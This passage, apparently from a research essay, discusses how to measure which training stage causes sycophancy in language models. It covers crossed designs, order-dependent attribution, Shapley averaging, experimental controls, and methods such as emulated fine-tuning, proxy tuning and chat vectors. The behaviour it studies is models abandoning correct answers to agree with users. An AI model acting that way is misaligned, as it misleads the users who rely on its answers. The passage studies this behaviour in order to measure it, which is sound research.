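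Comparing the tuned model with its SFT version can give a different answer from comparing it with a model tuned on balanced labels. Suppose a model gives way 30% of the time after SFT, 25% after tuning on the original labels and 10% after tuning on balanced ones. Preference tuning reduced the behaviour in both cases, but the original labels left it more common than the balanced ones did. The balanced condition separates the effect of the labels from the other effects of preference tuning.

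### Why shares of the blame mislead

Measuring the behaviour after each stage can't replace the crossed design, because the scores don't show how much of the behaviour each stage caused. Yang and colleagues report the SFT model's sycophancy score as a percentage of the preference-tuned model's. The figure is 112.9% for Tülu 3 on SycEval and averages 100.9% over all nine comparisons. A figure above 100% means that preference tuning lowered the score, so it can't be the share of the behaviour that SFT caused.

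Even when the shares attributed to each training stage add up to 100%, they depend on the order of the stages. For example, a base model might agree with mistaken users 10% of the time, and either its SFT examples or its preference labels might be enough to raise this to 60%, with no further increase from using both. Because SFT comes first, the measured rates are 10% for the base model, 60% after SFT and 60% after preference tuning, so the whole increase is attributed to SFT. But if the developer replaced the SFT examples, preference tuning would still raise the rate to 60%. *Portfolio Performance Attribution via Shapley Value* (2021) gives a similar example from finance, in which the first factor is credited with the whole result and the second with none.

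A behaviour may instead need both causes, such as a habit in the corpus and labels that reward it. It then appears only after preference tuning, so the labels seem to be the only cause, although changing the corpus would also have prevented it. *Decomposition scheme matters more than you may think* (2021) compares this kind of joint effect to instant coffee, which needs both powder and water. If you add the water last, the drink seems to come from the water alone.

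The invented results above have the same problem. Going from base A with original labels to base B with balanced labels lowers the behaviour by 50 percentage points. The labels account for 40 of those points if they change first, but only 35 if the base changes first.

*A Practitioner's Note on the Shapley-Owen-Shorrocks Decomposition* (Audoly, McGee and colleagues, 2025) recommends averaging over all the orders, which here attributes 37.5 points to the labels. The average doesn't depend on order, but it requires results for all four combinations, and a single number doesn't show the interaction.

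Changing the order of training stages can also change what each stage does. *Understanding the Synergy between SFT, RLVR, and OPD in LLM Post-Training* (2026) found that reinforcement learning on checkable answers could make a model much stronger but cause the next stage, learning from a teacher's feedback on the model's own answers, to harm it. *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* compares five training paths, including DPO before and after reinforcement learning.

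*Who Gets Credit or Blame?* (2025) estimates how a model would have behaved if a training stage had been different. This comes closer to addressing the right question than dividing a final score among training stages. The paper warns against treating its estimates as proof of anyone's fault, because each stage may reflect earlier decisions about data and labelling.

### Controls

A reward model inherits values from the base model it is built on, so researchers should run the experiment twice, once with the same reward model for every base and once with a new reward model built on each base. The difference between the results shows how much of the base's influence comes through the reward. This comparison requires reinforcement learning because DPO has no separate reward model to hold fixed.

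Two models trained with the same β can still move different distances from their SFT versions, because training stops early and one may learn faster. Researchers should therefore also compare them at equal KL divergence from those versions, measured on ordinary prompts that don't involve the behaviour. Matching the divergence on a sycophancy test instead would raise the log-odds of sycophancy more in the model that started out less sycophantic. Raising the log-odds of a behaviour by 2 takes a divergence of 0.33 from a starting rate of 50%, but only 0.08 from 1%.

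If both corpora contain answers written by preference-tuned assistants, changing the rest of the text may not remove what those answers teach. Huang and Cai measured how much more likely Olmo 3 was to abandon its verdict when the user stated the opposite opinion. That increase grew from 24 to 59 percentage points within 2,000 steps after midtraining introduced instruction data. Using only text from before late 2022 would exclude most chatbot answers from the corpus, and using human-written SFT examples would keep them out of the next stage.

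Instruction-like text doesn't always have this effect. Apertus, the multilingual model mentioned earlier, was also pretrained on some, but its score stayed low until SFT.

Applying the same supervised fine-tuning (SFT) to two base models can make them more alike, so it may help to include a version without SFT. Huang and Cai tested how well a base model predicts which questions will make its tuned version give way under pressure. For five Olmo 3 models trained by reinforcement learning directly from the base, using the base model as a predictor removed 33–94% of the prediction error left after accounting for behaviour without pressure. For the two 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 models that went through SFT, it removed less than 10%. The models without SFT may have changed less from their base, but the contrast suggests that SFT could hide much of the effect of a new corpus.

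**Capability.** The models should have similar scores on general benchmarks, and the test should use only questions that all of them answer correctly. A model that doesn't know the capital of Australia, for example, can't abandon the right answer when a user disagrees. A base model that seems to resist users may also only be worse at understanding them.

The test should be one that base models can answer. Huang and Cai labelled the turns "User" and "Assistant" in plain text, which base models can follow, and flagged checkpoints that failed questions with known answers. They also included a neutral reply in which the user only says they looked at the question again. After this reply, the checkpoint from the end of Olmo 3's main pretraining run abandoned its assigned verdict 46% of the time. Without the neutral reply for comparison, much of this instability would have looked like sycophancy.

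Giving every model the same first answer makes checkpoints easier to compare, but a model may defend its own answers differently. Huang and Cai also relied mainly on the probabilities of two verdict words, and these probabilities matched the model's written answers less well at some checkpoints. A good experiment would therefore also test ordinary conversations after SFT.

An effect of the base model that appears with 10,000 preference pairs may disappear with 100,000, as the gap between Llama and Gemma reward models did. Running the experiment with several amounts of data would show whether the labels eventually override the base. Researchers should keep the number of training steps the same, for example by repeating the smaller datasets, to tell whether extra data or extra training caused the change.

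### Moving a tuning update to another base

Researchers can estimate some of the missing combinations without retraining. Mitchell, Rafailov and colleagues (2023), in *An Emulator for Fine-Tuning Large Language Models using Small Language Models*, introduced emulated fine-tuning, which takes the change that tuning made in one model and adds it to another. For each possible next token, it calculates:

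new log-probability = log-probability in base B + (log-probability in tuned A − log-probability in base A)

It then rescales the results so the probabilities add up to one. In the ideal solution, the part in brackets equals reward/β plus a constant, so adding it to base B approximates the effect the same reward would have on B. The approximation is imperfect partly because the method rescales after every token instead of over whole answers.

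Suppose tuning raises base A's probability of agreeing that Sydney is the capital from 20% to 60%, which multiplies the odds by 6. If base B starts at 10%, its odds are 1 to 9. Multiplying them by 6 gives odds of 6 to 9, which is a probability of 40%.

In the invented experiment, base B reached 45% after training on the original labels. Emulation misses the extra 5 points because it assumes no interaction, meaning that the labels have the same effect on B as on A. It can estimate how much a better starting point would lower the final rate, but it can't test the weak claim because it assumes that the labels push both models in the same direction.

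Mitchell and colleagues tested the method on the Llama 1, Llama 2 and Falcon families. Combining a large base with the update from a small model closed nearly 70% of the gap in factual accuracy between the small and large tuned models. Using the update from a large model instead mainly improved helpfulness. They could also blend updates for helpfulness and harmlessness in any proportion. A researcher could similarly scale a sycophantic update by different amounts to imitate different values of β.

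Proxy tuning uses the same arithmetic on logits, the raw scores that a model converts into probabilities. In *Tuning Language Models by Proxy*, Liu, Han and colleagues (2024) applied the update from the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 to larger versions. On average, this closed 91% of the gap between the 13-billion-parameter base and Meta's tuned version, and 88% for the 70-billion-parameter model.

The results behind these averages vary widely by task. For the largest model, proxy tuning raised accuracy on arithmetic problems from 9.6% to 32.0%, compared with 51.8% for Meta's version. On a programming test, it scored 70.7%, far below the 89.2% of a directly tuned model and barely above the 68.9% of the small model that supplied the update.

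Proxy tuning also produced truthful answers 92.3% of the time on a set of misleading questions, compared with 85.8% for Meta's directly tuned version. If direct tuning makes a large model less truthful than proxy tuning does, proxy tuning could also underestimate how sycophantic the retrained model would be.

The method requires both models to divide text into the same tokens. *Sampling from Your Language Model One Byte at a Time* (2025) removes this restriction by working with bytes. It applied the update from a 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model to Llama 3.1 8B, and the combination consistently outperformed both the Llama base and the small tuned model.

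Chat vectors move the weights themselves:

new weights = weights of base B + (weights of tuned A − weights of base A)

In *Chat Vector*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2023) trained Llama 2 further on 3.1 billion tokens of Traditional Chinese text, then added the difference in weights between Meta's chat model and the original base. This resembles the experiment needed here because it changes the training text and reuses an update that includes preference tuning. The new model scored 7.03 out of 10 for following instructions, compared with 6.13 for a version fine-tuned on Chinese examples. On prompts involving insults, 13.5% of its answers were unsafe, compared with 66% for the fine-tuned version.

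The vector also carried over unwanted features. When the researchers added it to another Chinese version of Llama, only 20.9% of the answers to safety prompts were in Chinese. Halving the vector fixed this but cut the instruction score from 7.07 to 4.61. Meta's data wasn't available, so Huang and colleagues couldn't repeat Meta's preference tuning on the new base and compare the results. It's therefore unclear how closely a chat vector matches the training it replaces.

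Adding one model's weight changes to another works only if the two models have the same layout and similar internal organisation. In *Efficient Model Development through Fine-tuning Transfer*, Lin, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2025) moved the combined SFT and DPO update of Tülu 3 from Llama 3.1 to Llama 3.0. The resulting model scored 82.9% on an instruction-following test, against 81.7% for the original. To isolate the effect of preference tuning, a researcher could subtract the SFT model's weights, instead of the base model's, from those of the preference-tuned model.

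They also fine-tuned five pretraining checkpoints of OLMo 2 on the same mathematics data and added each resulting weight update to the other checkpoints. The final checkpoint scored 65.5% on arithmetic problems before fine-tuning and 75.5% afterwards. It scored 77.1% with the update from a checkpoint 6,000 steps earlier, but 19.6% with the update from a much earlier one. If transfer can fail this badly within one pretraining run, simply adding an update is unlikely to work between models trained separately on different corpora.

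Newer methods are designed to overcome this. *Transporting Task Vectors across Different Architectures without Training* (2026) rotates one model's internal representations to match another's, so that updates can move between models with different widths and pretraining data. *Update Your Transformer to the Latest Release* (2025) also transfers fine-tuning between model versions, and recommends that developers check the results for biases.

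*Enhancing Diffusion Language Models with Autoregressive Post-Training Weights* (2026) moved instruction tuning from Qwen2.5 to Dream-7B, a diffusion model derived from the same family. Transferring a preference update in a similar way could give an early indication of whether sycophancy survives that change of architecture, although the two models' shared origin makes success more likely.

Mitchell, Liu, Huang, Lin and their colleagues did not measure sycophancy, so anyone using these methods should first retrain at least one combination and compare the result with the estimate. If the result differs from the estimate by more than runs with different seeds differ from each other, the remaining combinations need real training too.
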